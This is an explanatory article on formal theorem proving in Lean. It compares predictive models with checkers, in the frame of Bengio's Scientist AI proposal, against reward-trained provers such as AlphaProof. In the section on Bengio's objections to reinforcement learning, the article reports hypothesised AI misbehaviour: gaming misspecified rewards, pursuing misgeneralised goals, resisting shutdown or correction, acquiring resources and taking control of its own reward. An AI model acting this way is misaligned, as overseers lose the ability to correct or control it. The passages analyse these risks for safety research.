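# Formal theorem proving by prediction and verification, compared with reward-trained provers

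## Proof checkers, proof search and how provers are trained

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs as code, in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The software for this is called a proof assistant. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) names Lean as the most popular one among mathematicians. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. A proof assistant contains a checker, a program that accepts a finished proof if every inference is valid and rejects it otherwise. AI researchers have paired these checkers with language models that write the proofs. The model, search procedure and checker together are called a *prover*.

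The best-known provers, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, contain a model trained by reward. The model attempts proofs, and training shifts it towards those the checker accepted. But if a checker catches every wrong proof, the model that proposes proofs may not need training by reward. It could instead keep predicting what a proof of the theorem would probably look like until one prediction passes. Whether reward is needed also matters outside mathematics. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed, under the name Scientist AI, that developers can build capable AI without training it to achieve outcomes, and theorem proving offers a way to test that idea against an exact score.

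A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, but it doesn't make a model more likely to write valid ones. If a model writes a valid proof of some theorem once in a million attempts, it will take about a million attempts on average to get a proof the checker accepts. So the dispute is over how likely a model is to write a valid proof on each attempt, and how much compute a search needs to find one.

### A proof in Lean, line by line

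Here is a complete Lean proof that "a and b" implies "b and a". The text after each double dash is a comment, which Lean ignores.

```lean
theorem flip_and (a b : Prop) (h : a ∧ b) : b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro   -- two goals left: b, then a
  exact h.right     -- one goal left: a
  exact h.left      -- no goals left
```

The first line states the theorem. The letters `a` and `b` stand for any two propositions, `h` is the hypothesis that both hold, and the claim follows the last colon. The word `by` marks the start of a proof written in tactics, which are commands that each advance the proof. Before and after each tactic, Lean can display the proof state, which consists of the available hypotheses and the remaining goals. At the start, the only goal is `b ∧ a`.

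`apply And.intro` applies the rule that a proof of one statement and a proof of another together prove their conjunction. Lean therefore replaces the goal with two smaller ones, `b` and `a`. The next tactic closes the first goal with the right half of `h`, which is a proof of `b`. The last tactic closes the second goal with the left half, which is a proof of `a`.

If the second tactic had been `exact h.left`, Lean would have immediately rejected it with an error message, because a proof of `a` does not prove `b`. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) lists type mismatches, unknown identifiers, unsolved goals and timeouts as the usual errors. These messages help a prover because they locate a mistake within a proof long before the proof is finished.

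Tactics are instructions for building a *proof term*, a single expression that contains the entire argument, as Lean's tutorial chapter *Tactics* explains. For `flip_and`, the term is `fun a b h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`, a function that returns the two halves of the hypothesis `h` in reverse order. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so it checks a proof by checking that the term's type matches the theorem's statement.

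That last check is the job of the kernel, a small trusted core. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, and a bug in a tactic cannot make the system unsound because the kernel rejects any faulty term the tactic produces. The kernel is kept small to make it trustworthy, according to *What is the kernel?*. A separate program can also repeat the check. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026), for instance, runs every submitted proof through Lean's own kernel and an independently written one.

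The kernel applies the same rules to a proof term whether it came from a mathematician, a model that has only imitated textbooks or a model trained with reward for months. It certifies the formal statement but does not check whether that statement expresses what its author meant, a distinction that Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*.

Real proofs rely heavily on a shared library, Mathlib. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code. Provers can cite its results and learn from its human-written proofs.

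### From a predictive model to a prover

A predictive model gives high probability to data like its training data. Given the first line of `flip_and`, it can write a whole proof one token at a time, and Lean can then check the result. This already works as a prover, and researchers call the method whole-proof generation. Its advantage, as *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) points out, is that any existing language model can do it without adaptation.

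The drawback is that the model can't see the proof state as it writes. The state at the tenth line depends on the first nine tactics, which haven't been run yet. The model has to work out the state and choose the tactic at the same time, and an error on line two makes everything after it useless.

In stepwise search, the prover shows the model the actual proof state, so the model doesn't have to guess it. The prover samples several tactics from the model, runs each one in Lean and discards those that fail. Each tactic that works leads to a new proof state, where the process repeats. For `flip_and`, the samples might include `exact h`, which fails because the halves are in the wrong order; `apply And.intro`, which leaves two goals; and `exact h.symm`, which uses a library result to finish the proof in one step. The attempts form a tree that branches in two ways. When the prover has several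 tactics to choose from, only one needs to succeed, but when a tactic splits a goal in two, the prover must prove both parts.

With eight workable tactics at every state, such a tree contains about a billion ten-step sequences. The model's probabilities already steer the search by determining which tactics are proposed. A *value estimate* adds a forecast of how far each state is from a finished proof, so that the prover can spend its time on promising branches. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's estimate $V$ as minus the number of tactics on the longest remaining branch. The proof of `flip_and` printed above has three tactics, but each branch needs only one after the split, so the starting value is −2.

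AlphaProof then repeatedly walks down the tree, at each state $s$ taking the tactic $a$ with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad Q(s,a)=\gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}.$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gives the tactic, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. The constant $\gamma$ is below one, so $Q$ equals 1 for a goal one step from completion and shrinks as the remaining distance grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, five steps give about 0.66. The other term favours tactics that the model considers likely and the search has tried less often. Its weight is set by $c(s)$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly it favours the tactics the model rates as more likely. When a goal has split into parts, the prover instead works first on the unproved part that looks hardest.

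A value estimate can be learned without reward training. Any finished human proof shows how many steps remained at each point, and both Hubert and colleagues and Kripner and Straka first fit the value estimate to those counts, which is ordinary prediction. A prover can also work without a learned value estimate. Kripner and Straka cite BFS-Prover, which has none and still scores 72.95% on miniF2F, a standard test set. Its developers argue that simple search can beat more elaborate search when the underlying model is large. How a prover searches and how its model learned are separate design choices, so comparing two provers that differ in both shows little about the effect of either.

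Some gains from search do not depend on learning. In a representative NanoProof run, 32% of proof states had duplicate tactic samples, and 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal the prover was already trying to prove. Forcing more variety in the first token of each tactic raised the score on miniF2F's validation problems by 2.0 percentage points at a small search budget.

Many recent systems fit neither category. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose language model in a loop. The model edits a Lean file, receives the compiler's errors after each edit, looks up library results and determines when the proof is ready to submit. After a rejection, it writes itself a summary and continues. One successful attempt took 1,123 such rounds.

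### Four ways to train the model

*Supervised training* adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each next token or tactic in existing proofs. *Expert iteration* has the model attempt new theorems, keeps the proofs that the checker accepts, trains the model on them in the same way, and repeats. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the model to increase the reward its own attempts receive, which in this field depends on whether the checker accepts them. *Test-time reinforcement learning* applies reinforcement learning to many variants of one hard problem while the prover is still trying to solve it.

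Researchers use these labels loosely. NanoProof's "self-improvement loop" stores the proofs that Lean accepts and trains on them. This is expert iteration by the definition above, but Kripner and Straka describe it as reinforcement learning.

All of these routes begin with prediction. A model that has never seen Lean code will almost never write a valid tactic, let alone a proof, so a loop that learns from successes would have nothing to learn from. Before starting the loop, Kripner and Straka therefore train their model on general mathematical text and then on human-written proofs from a dataset of 92,927 proof trees extracted from Mathlib. The loop also needs a large supply of unproved statements, which come from autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into Lean. The sampling favours theorems that the prover proves only some of the time, because it has little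 left to learn from those it always proves and gets no proofs to train on from those it never proves.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

Provers try each problem many times, so their scores are reported with the number of attempts. *Pass@$k$* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt at a problem has probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a 1% chance per attempt solves the problem within 100 attempts about 63% of the time.

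In formal mathematics, a user can obtain the result that pass@k measures by making k attempts, because an exact checker identifies any correct proof among them. In most other fields, pass@k would overstate the model's usefulness, since somebody would still have to pick out the one good answer from, say, a hundred.

The probability $p$ is unknown, so evaluators estimate pass@k from a sample. They run $n$ attempts at a problem, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ successes, and compute

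$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. If one of four attempts succeeds and $k=2$, three of the six possible pairs leave out the success, so the estimate is $1-3/6 = 0.5$. Putting the observed success rate of one quarter into the earlier formula would give $1-(3/4)^2 \approx 0.44$. That method gives estimates that are too low on average when $k$ is greater than one, because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$. Counting groups avoids this bias because each group of $k$ attempts is a fair trial of pass@k, and the estimate averages over all of them. A benchmark score is the mean of these estimates over its problems.

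*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists miniF2F scores for Goedel-Prover-V2, an existing 8-billion-parameter prover, at different numbers of attempts per problem. The score rises from 84.6% at the fewest attempts listed to 90.2% at 8,192. The gain is less than six points because the model has only a very small chance per attempt of solving most of the remaining problems.

The size of an attempt varies too. Moalla and colleagues note that one attempt by the prover Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one by AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work, and that the papers on both systems report the result as pass@1. Moalla and colleagues therefore compare systems by dollars spent per problem. Pass@k remains the right measure for comparing two versions of one model under the same search procedure, and the argument over reward training mostly uses it for that comparison.

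### The benchmarks

Four collections of problems come up repeatedly. The oldest and easiest is miniF2F, which *Pythagoras-Prover* describes as 488 Lean statements from high-school competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), half for validation and half for testing. Manrique and colleagues report that the best test score rose from 29.2% in 2021 to 99.6% four years later. Moalla and colleagues left miniF2F out of their experiments because, they say, modern models essentially saturate it. It can still separate training methods for small models, since NanoProof, which its developers trained from scratch on a modest budget, proves 50.8% of the test problems in 16 attempts.

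ProofNet has 371 undergraduate-level problems, many of them textbook exercises in subjects such as linear algebra and analysis. They require less ingenuity than olympiad problems but more familiarity with Mathlib's definitions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found some of the statements underspecified, so even a perfect score on the original version would be hard to interpret.

*PutnamBench* contains 672 Lean 4 problems from the Putnam, the leading undergraduate mathematics competition in North America. When the benchmark appeared in July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024), one of its creators, reported that the provers they had tried solved only one of the 640 Lean problems it then contained. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard of January 2026, on which Aleph Prover had solved 668 problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86 with 184 attempts per problem, so strength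 on miniF2F carried over poorly. By the end of September 2026, several systems had reported solving all 672 problems, and *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists Aleph Prover, Humanfia and systems from NEAR AI and Astrio among them.

Provers have reached a full score on PutnamBench, so they now compete there only on price. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page gives an average of about $74 per problem and a maximum of $1,469. Moalla and colleagues reached the same score for an estimated $17.86 per problem.

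The fourth collection consists of several overlapping sets of historical IMO problems. *Sage* (2026) counts 398 past problems, of which 223 had human-verified Lean statements in July 2026. The missing ones are disproportionately geometry, which is awkward to state in Lean. Hubert and colleagues had experts formalize a separate set of 258 problems, called formal-imo: 107 in algebra, 77 in combinatorics and 74 in number theory. It is much harder than miniF2F. With its largest budget, AlphaProof solved 58.3% of formal-imo, compared with 99.6% of a corrected miniF2F test set. *LEAP* (2026) adds a newer set of 60 problems, half of which range up to the hardest IMO level. Frontier systems have since surpassed AlphaProof, and h1 proved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad.

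miniF2F and PutnamBench no longer separate the strongest provers, so harder benchmarks are now used to compare them. The best h1 run proves 90 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, a collection of algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. It also proves 78 of 100 research conjectures that already have informal solutions, and 14 of the 23 graduate-level theorems in FormalQualBench.

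## The case that a predictive model and a checker are enough

Bengio is developing Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The proposal covers AI in general and uses mathematics mostly for examples, but a predictive model paired with a proof checker has almost the same structure as the system he wants to build.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The central component is a neural network that LawZero calls the Predictor. It takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an answer of 0.05. An ordinary language model instead computes how likely a piece of text is to come next. If enough people have written that the Earth is flat, the model will rate that sentence as likely text even though it is false.

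LawZero wants to teach the Predictor this difference by writing the training data in two forms. It would present measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and everything else as claims made by particular sources. The Predictor then has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Most subjects offer only such claims, as Bengio acknowledged in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Mathematics has unusually many facts because anyone can run a checker on a proof.

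Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the target of training as a Bayesian posterior:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Here $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context, $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ records, and $P_0$ is a broad prior, for example one that favours explanations with short descriptions. This posterior is the training objective's only minimum. If $y$ is a mathematical statement that the axioms in $x$ settle, the posterior is exactly 0 or 1, so any probability in between comes from a lack of computing power, not of data. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to approach the posterior as computing power grows, but they leave to future work the size of the remaining error, which is what matters for hard theorems.

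A network that only returns probabilities can't produce a proof, so the design includes a generator that proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "generator" and calls the Predictor the estimator, while the formal paper calls the generator the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a conjecture. The Predictor could directly estimate whether the conjecture is true, but it may do better if the generator first writes a proof sketch. The Predictor then assigns a probability to each statement in the sketch, and the system can average over several sketches.

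A prediction can also change what happens. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing to lose. A system that developers reward when its predictions come true would have the same incentive to influence the outcome.

LawZero's answer is a training rule called *consequence invariance*. The training objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep must not favour a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, which concerns relabellings of future outcomes that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training must treat a Predictor and its counterpart under any such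 relabelling alike. A training process that favoured some outcomes would fail this condition, because swapping the outcomes would change which Predictor it favoured. The Predictor may still forecast the consequences of an answer when asked about them.

### Why Bengio rejects reinforcement learning

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he once showed a group of reinforcement learning researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil." He objects to the method because it produces systems with goals nobody chose.

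In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe several ways that training with rewards can go wrong. A reward may differ from what people want, and a capable system will exploit the difference. Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Almost any goal also gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. In their most extreme case, an agent works out that its reward is a number in a computer's memory and takes control of that number.

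Little of this applies directly to today's provers. A checker's verdict is about as precise as a reward can be, although a prover might still exploit a misstated theorem. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers might operate narrow agents safely if limits on the agents' abilities keep the risk of losing control small. AlphaProof, which acts by choosing Lean tactics, looks like such an agent. The safety argument doesn't depend on AlphaProof being dangerous, however. Theorem proving matters to the argument because reward training has produced strong reasoning there. If strong reasoning requires such training, developers of general systems will have a powerful motive to use it too.

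### Theorem proving as an instance of the design

Fornasiere and colleagues place their design in a tradition from the theory of computation that pairs a powerful, untrusted prover with a limited, trusted verifier. A Lean prover is a literal example, with a model as the generator that writes tactics or whole proofs and the kernel as the judge. The kernel is a better judge than any trained estimator because its verdict is exact and it was never trained, so it could not have learned a preference. A Predictor could still help by estimating whether a proposed lemma is true before the prover spends hours on it.

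The proposal does not require a purely predictive generator. Fornasiere and colleagues insist on neutrality only for the estimator. They write that the generator need not meet the same safety standard, because a misleading argument does little harm if a neutral judge evaluates it. Bengio and colleagues likewise allow the code around the Predictor to query an untrusted agent, as long as a Predictor screens the agent's proposals. A reward-trained model that submits its proofs to Lean's kernel would therefore not obviously violate the proposal.

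Bengio makes a stronger claim than the design requires, telling 80,000 Hours that "you don't need to do reinforcement learning" at all. A comparison with AlphaProof can test only the capability part of this claim, which is whether a generator trained purely to predict can prove as much as one trained by reward. If it can't, LawZero could still use a reward-trained generator and have a trustworthy judge check its output, but Bengio would lose his best-measured example of capability without reward.

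It is less clear whether consequence invariance would forbid training the Predictor itself on a checker's verdicts. Bengio and colleagues say that the rule excludes reinforcement learning whose reward creates a preference about future states of the world. Whether Lean accepts a proof depends on the proof and the theorem, not on anything that happens afterwards. But Bengio and colleagues also exclude feedback loops in which a model's deployed outputs generate its own training signal, and a prover that learns from scores on its own attempts comes close to such a loop.

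### Known rules and unlimited data

A model that learns only from human proofs may never get much better than the humans who wrote them. Bengio and colleagues addressed this limit in 2025 with an analogy to Go. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, yet computing perfect play is infeasible, and strong play takes a large neural network. A network that imitates expert games can learn to play like the best humans. They argue that AlphaGo became superhuman because it could train on synthetic games generated from the rules. They think that, in general, describing how a domain works takes far less information than answering questions about it well. A system that has the description can generate as much training data as its computing resources allow.

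In formal mathematics, a program can apply Lean's rules to known theorems and record what follows, which yields new theorems with correct proofs. A model can then learn to predict those proofs without any reward signal.

AlphaGo's self-play was reinforcement learning, since wins and losses shaped which moves the program came to prefer. Bengio and colleagues do not mention this when they draw the analogy. Go is good evidence that known rules can free a system from the limits of human data, but not that this can happen without a reward.

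Generating theorems at random also lacks an advantage of self-play in games, where the opponent improves along with the player and so keeps the games relevant to strong play. Randomly applying logical rules produces true statements, but most are of no interest, such as ever longer variants of `flip_and`. A model could learn to predict their proofs perfectly and still be poor at olympiad problems. The method therefore also needs a good way to choose statements.

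In 2026 Bengio made a stronger claim, telling 80,000 Hours he believed Scientist AI could turn out more capable than current systems, though he did not present this as a result. LawZero would train it to reason in explicit statements that break an argument into steps, as a mathematical proof does. A current model's chain of thought, he said, can contain nonsense that still passes the tests developers use in training. The advantage should be smallest in formal mathematics, because Lean already requires every prover to break its arguments into valid steps. A gain there would have to come from better judgement about which lemmas to attempt.

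### How many samples a proof takes

The *coverage argument* is the main technical reason to think that a predictive model and a checker might suffice. Because an exact checker can identify a valid proof among many failed attempts, the model can give valid proofs a low total probability, as long as one is likely to turn up within the number of attempts available. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, and a 95% chance of success takes about $3/p$.

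Suppose a proof has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $q$. A complete attempt succeeds with probability $q^n$, so the prover needs $1/q^n$ attempts on average. If the prover can recognize a right step as soon as the model proposes it, it can keep that step and resample only the next one. This takes an average of $1/q$ tries per step, or $n/q$ in total. A 20-step proof then takes an average of $20/q$ step tries, instead of $1/q^{20}$ complete attempts.

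| Chance of each step being right | Complete proofs sampled, checked only at the end | Single steps sampled, each right step recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 87 | 25 |
| 0.5 | about 1 million | 40 |
| 0.3 | about 29 billion | about 67 |

The middle column grows exponentially with the length of the proof, while the right-hand column grows linearly. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about Scientist AI, Bengio used similar arithmetic to argue that training is very unlikely to produce a goal-directed agent by accident. He assumed that about one Go move in a hundred is good and that a player needs about a hundred good moves to win, so random play wins with probability $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$. A prover would face the same odds if it sampled a hundred-step proof with a 1% chance of getting each step right and no feedback before the end. If it could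 recognize each right step, it would need about 10,000 tries.

Lean provides only part of that recognition. It rejects invalid tactics at once, but it accepts every valid one, including those that lead nowhere. Suppose half of a model's tactics are right, 30% are invalid and 20% are valid but useless. After Lean removes the invalid ones, the chance that a remaining tactic is right is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A run of 20 such tactics then succeeds about once in 840 attempts. That is much better than the one in a million expected without Lean, but it still takes far more work than the 40 single steps needed if every wrong tactic were recognized at once.

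A proof plan can narrow the gap further. Lean lets a prover state intermediate lemmas, leave their proofs blank and check that the theorem follows from them. If a plan divides the 20-step proof into four separate lemmas of five steps each, a model with a 0.5 chance per step needs an average of $2^5 = 32$ attempts per lemma and 128 in all, because Lean can verify each finished lemma with certainty. This total excludes the work of finding the plan, which may be the hardest part. A value estimate fitted to human proofs can also help the prover identify promising steps without reward training.

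The same arithmetic gives a reason to expect progress from prediction alone. The usual training loss on a proof is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that proof. The expected number of samples needed to reproduce the proof is $1/p$, the exponential of the loss. For a 20-step proof, raising the probability of each step from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the loss from 20 bits to about 6.4 and cuts the number of samples by a factor of about 12,000. So as a model's loss on unseen proofs falls steadily, the number of samples it needs to find them falls exponentially. Other valid proofs of the same theorem can only lower that number.

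However, the coverage argument has force only when drawing about $1/p$ samples is feasible. A language model typically gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited sampling it would find any proof short enough for it to write, but so would a program that listed all strings in order. Developers can measure the loss only on theorems with known proofs, and $p$ may be far lower on much harder theorems.

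Real proofs are also less uniform than the example. A hard proof may consist of many routine steps and one idea that the model gives a one-in-a-million probability. Finding that idea takes about a million tries, even if the prover recognizes every right step, and better prediction of the routine steps doesn't reduce that number. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether reward training makes such ideas more likely or mostly improves the routine steps.

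### When an experiment is only a computation

Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised the old worry that a system that only predicts will always lag behind one that acts, because it cannot run experiments to find out how things work. Bengio replied that making the best predictions from existing data is a separate problem from deciding what new data to collect. A good predictor can help with the second problem by estimating how much an experiment would reduce the uncertainty between rival theories. It can also learn from records of what any agent tried and what happened next, so the data doesn't have to come from its own actions.

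In biology or physics, somebody still has to carry out the experiment. Fornasiere and colleagues say that Scientist AI runs no experiments itself, and that when two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over both instead of looking for a test to decide between them. In formal mathematics, an experiment is only a computation. A prover can find out whether a tactic works in a proof state by running it in Lean. LawZero wants such results in its training data, which includes the outputs of executed programs. A program could try tactics on millions of proof states and record the results, and a model could learn to predict them.

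This answers the objection that learning requires action in the world, but it doesn't remove the need for trial and error. The prover still has to choose which tactics to try, and random choices will mostly fail. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues compared the general problem to that of a visually impaired person who must find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The person can reason from the mountains already visited, but can't be sure of having found them all without checking every spot. A theorem prover gets even less guidance, because a checker only passes or fails a finished attempt, and proof states reveal only some of the progress in between. One tool Bengio and colleagues propose for such searches is the GFlowNet, a generative model that samples in proportion to a reward instead of maximizing it. A generator that chooses its own attempts and then learns to predict the ones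 Lean accepted is doing expert iteration.

LawZero could test much of this directly by training a model without reward, pairing it with Lean and running it on the standard benchmarks. The papers that set out the proposal include no such test. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and the formal 2026 paper contains definitions, arguments and a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with evaluations of each component at increasing scales. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero still had to show, with small models or by fine-tuning existing ones, that its method makes models more honest without making them less capable.

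The available evidence on capability therefore comes from other groups' provers, whose models predict the next token rather than whether a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could also predict the next token, by estimating the probability of statements about how a text continues, though they have not verified this experimentally. If they are right, the success of a prover trained only on next-token prediction would be evidence in favour of Scientist AI. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a Predictor might learn things that next-token training misses.

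## The case for reward training: AlphaProof

Advocates of reward training argue that a model trained only to predict human work will stall near the level of that work. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes this argument for AI in general and gives AlphaProof as its first example. Silver also co-wrote the AlphaProof paper, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

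### The argument from experience

Silver and Sutton agree that imitating humans reproduces many abilities at a competent level. But they write that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important tasks. They think developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. That data also lacks new theorems, since nobody has proved them yet.

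Their remedy is data that improves as the model does. When a prover trains on its own successful proofs, a stronger model can solve harder problems, and their proofs contain steps that easier problems didn't need. Silver and Sutton predict that "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped". That would count against Bengio's idea of generating theorems from known rules, because randomly generated theorems don't get harder as the model improves.

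Silver and Sutton also argue that imitation passes on human mistakes. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past both by testing their ideas against the world, and AlphaProof tested its proofs in Lean. It started from around a hundred thousand human proofs and, by their count, generated a hundred million more.

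This argument supports learning from experience more clearly than it supports training with reward. Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error, and they include systems that adapt to feedback without changing their weights. Under that definition, a frozen predictive model that reads Lean's error messages and tries again is doing reinforcement learning. Bengio also wants models to learn from the results of experiments, as long as they learn to predict those results. He disagrees with Silver and Sutton about whether a model should learn to favour whatever succeeds.

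Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience increases some safety risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, and reasoning that no longer resembles human reasoning may be harder to interpret. They propose correcting badly chosen rewards along the way. For example, if people show concern about an agent that makes paperclips, its reward can change long before it uses up the Earth's resources. This only works if the agent accepts the correction, and Bengio worries that a capable agent would have a reason to resist it.

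### Learning to write Lean

AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter model takes a proof state and returns six suggested tactics and a value estimate. Hubert and colleagues first trained it to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, making roughly 50 passes over the data. They left out all Lean code, so the model couldn't have memorized formal solutions to the test problems, although the data may have included informal ones.

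They then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 pairs from Mathlib, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic that a human used there. The proof of `flip_and` would yield three such pairs, the first matching the goal `b ∧ a` with the tactic `apply And.intro`. This stage was small, with about 5 million tokens of tactics and about 10 TPU-days of training (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day).

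At this point AlphaProof was still a supervised prover. Almost everything the model learned afterwards came from proofs that AlphaProof had found itself.

### Eighty million practice problems

*alphaproof and the imo* points out that AlphaProof needs problems to work on, whereas a Go program can practise by playing itself. Hubert and colleagues got these problems by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, to translate problems into Lean. Experts wrote the first 2,500 or so translations by hand. The translator then repeatedly translated problems that already had a correct translation, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove each attempt equivalent to the correct one. Hubert and colleagues added the successful attempts to the translator's training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. The translator eventually turned about 1 million problems into about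 80 million Lean statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. This took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the main training run.

Many of the translations are wrong. On a sample of 50 IMO problems, the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. But a wrong translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practise on. For example, if the translator omits the condition that a number is positive, the statement may become false, and AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. AlphaProof tries to disprove the statement in about half of its attempts.

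### The main training loop

In each attempt, AlphaProof runs a tree search on one statement until it finds a proof or disproof or uses up its budget. Each tactic has a reward of −1. The *return* from a proof state is the total reward from there to the end of the proof, so shorter proofs have higher returns.

When a tactic splits a goal into parts, AlphaProof takes the minimum of the parts' returns instead of their sum. Suppose one split leaves parts that need 3 and 12 tactics, and another leaves parts that need 7 and 8. Adding the returns would give −15 for both splits, but the minimum rule gives −12 for the first and −8 for the second. Hubert and colleagues like this rule because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

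A scheduler decides which statements to try next. New statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time get full weight. A statement that it keeps failing to solve gets a tenth of that weight, and one that it has proved twelve times in a row gets a thousandth. The scheduler drops statements that AlphaProof has disproved. The search budget for a new statement is 250 *simulations*, each of which is one walk down the tree to a new proof state. Every recent failure raises the budget by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000. The practice problems therefore get harder as the model improves, which is what Silver and Sutton ask for.

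AlphaProof discards its failed attempts and adds the successful ones to a store of 60 million pairs of proof states and tactics. The model trains on a mixture of 90% stored pairs and 10% original Mathlib pairs. The part that suggests tactics learns to give the successful tactics a higher probability, as it did with human tactics in the supervised stage. Only the value estimate is trained on the rewards of −1. It learns to predict the return and steers the search towards short proofs. The main loop is therefore a form of expert iteration, although Hubert and colleagues call it reinforcement learning.

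The model influences the search mainly through which six tactics it suggests and the values it assigns to the resulting states. The probability it gives a suggested tactic hardly affects how often the search tries that tactic. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives the temperature $\tau$ in the search formula as 200, so the search raises each probability to the power 1/200. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.997, and a probability of 0.001 becomes 0.966. A proof state gets a second batch of six tactics only after about 2,150 visits, so a search can fail just because the right tactic wasn't in the first batch.

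### How far the main training took it

The main loop ran for about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Hubert and colleagues plot the solve rate over this period on miniF2F's validation problems, formal-imo, and 189 Putnam problems that they kept out of training. With 4,000 simulations per problem, all three rates improve consistently.

Each curve begins with the supervised model, before any reward training. That starting score matters most for Bengio's claim, but the paper doesn't report it in its text or supplementary tables. Hubert described it in a 2025 lecture for a Berkeley course. According to *AlphaProof*, a set of notes on the lecture (cnfjlhj, 2026), he said that a model trained only on Mathlib still solved close to 0% of IMO-style problems. The notes are secondhand and omit how much search the model used. If they are accurate, nearly all of AlphaProof's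 score on olympiad problems came after the supervised stage.

Another graph is directly relevant to the coverage argument. It compares *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different stages of the main training, by how many simulations each needs to reach a given solve rate on historical IMO problems. The final model solves about 30% of them with only 300 simulations, a rate that earlier checkpoints don't reach even with vastly more search.

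If reward training had only made every proof 1,000 times easier to find, an earlier checkpoint would need about 300,000 simulations to reach the 30% that the final model reaches with 300. On the graph's logarithmic scale of search effort, its curve would have the same shape as the final model's but lie further to the right. The early curves never catch up within the range that Hubert and colleagues plot. Some may have levelled off for good, while others might catch up if given far more search than anyone tried.

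AlphaProof's search settings may explain part of the gap. Suppose a proof depends on a tactic that the model gives a 1% probability. Six independent suggestions would include it about 6% of the time. When they don't, the search goes deeper into the consequences of the wrong tactics, and thousands of extra simulations may add nothing. If training raises the probability to 30%, six suggestions include the tactic about 88% of the time. Sampling new suggestions sooner might therefore help a weak checkpoint much more than a strong one. The graph shows that early checkpoints can't catch up using AlphaProof's search, but another search procedure might narrow the gap.

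### Training on a single problem

When a problem remains unsolved, AlphaProof resumes training. A few days after Google DeepMind announced the system, Rute (2024) suggested in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* why this might work so well. Independent attempts waste resources, he wrote, because no information passes from one to the next. The branches of a search tree share their opening steps, but they don't learn from each other either. A prover that trains between attempts can apply what it learned from one to the next.

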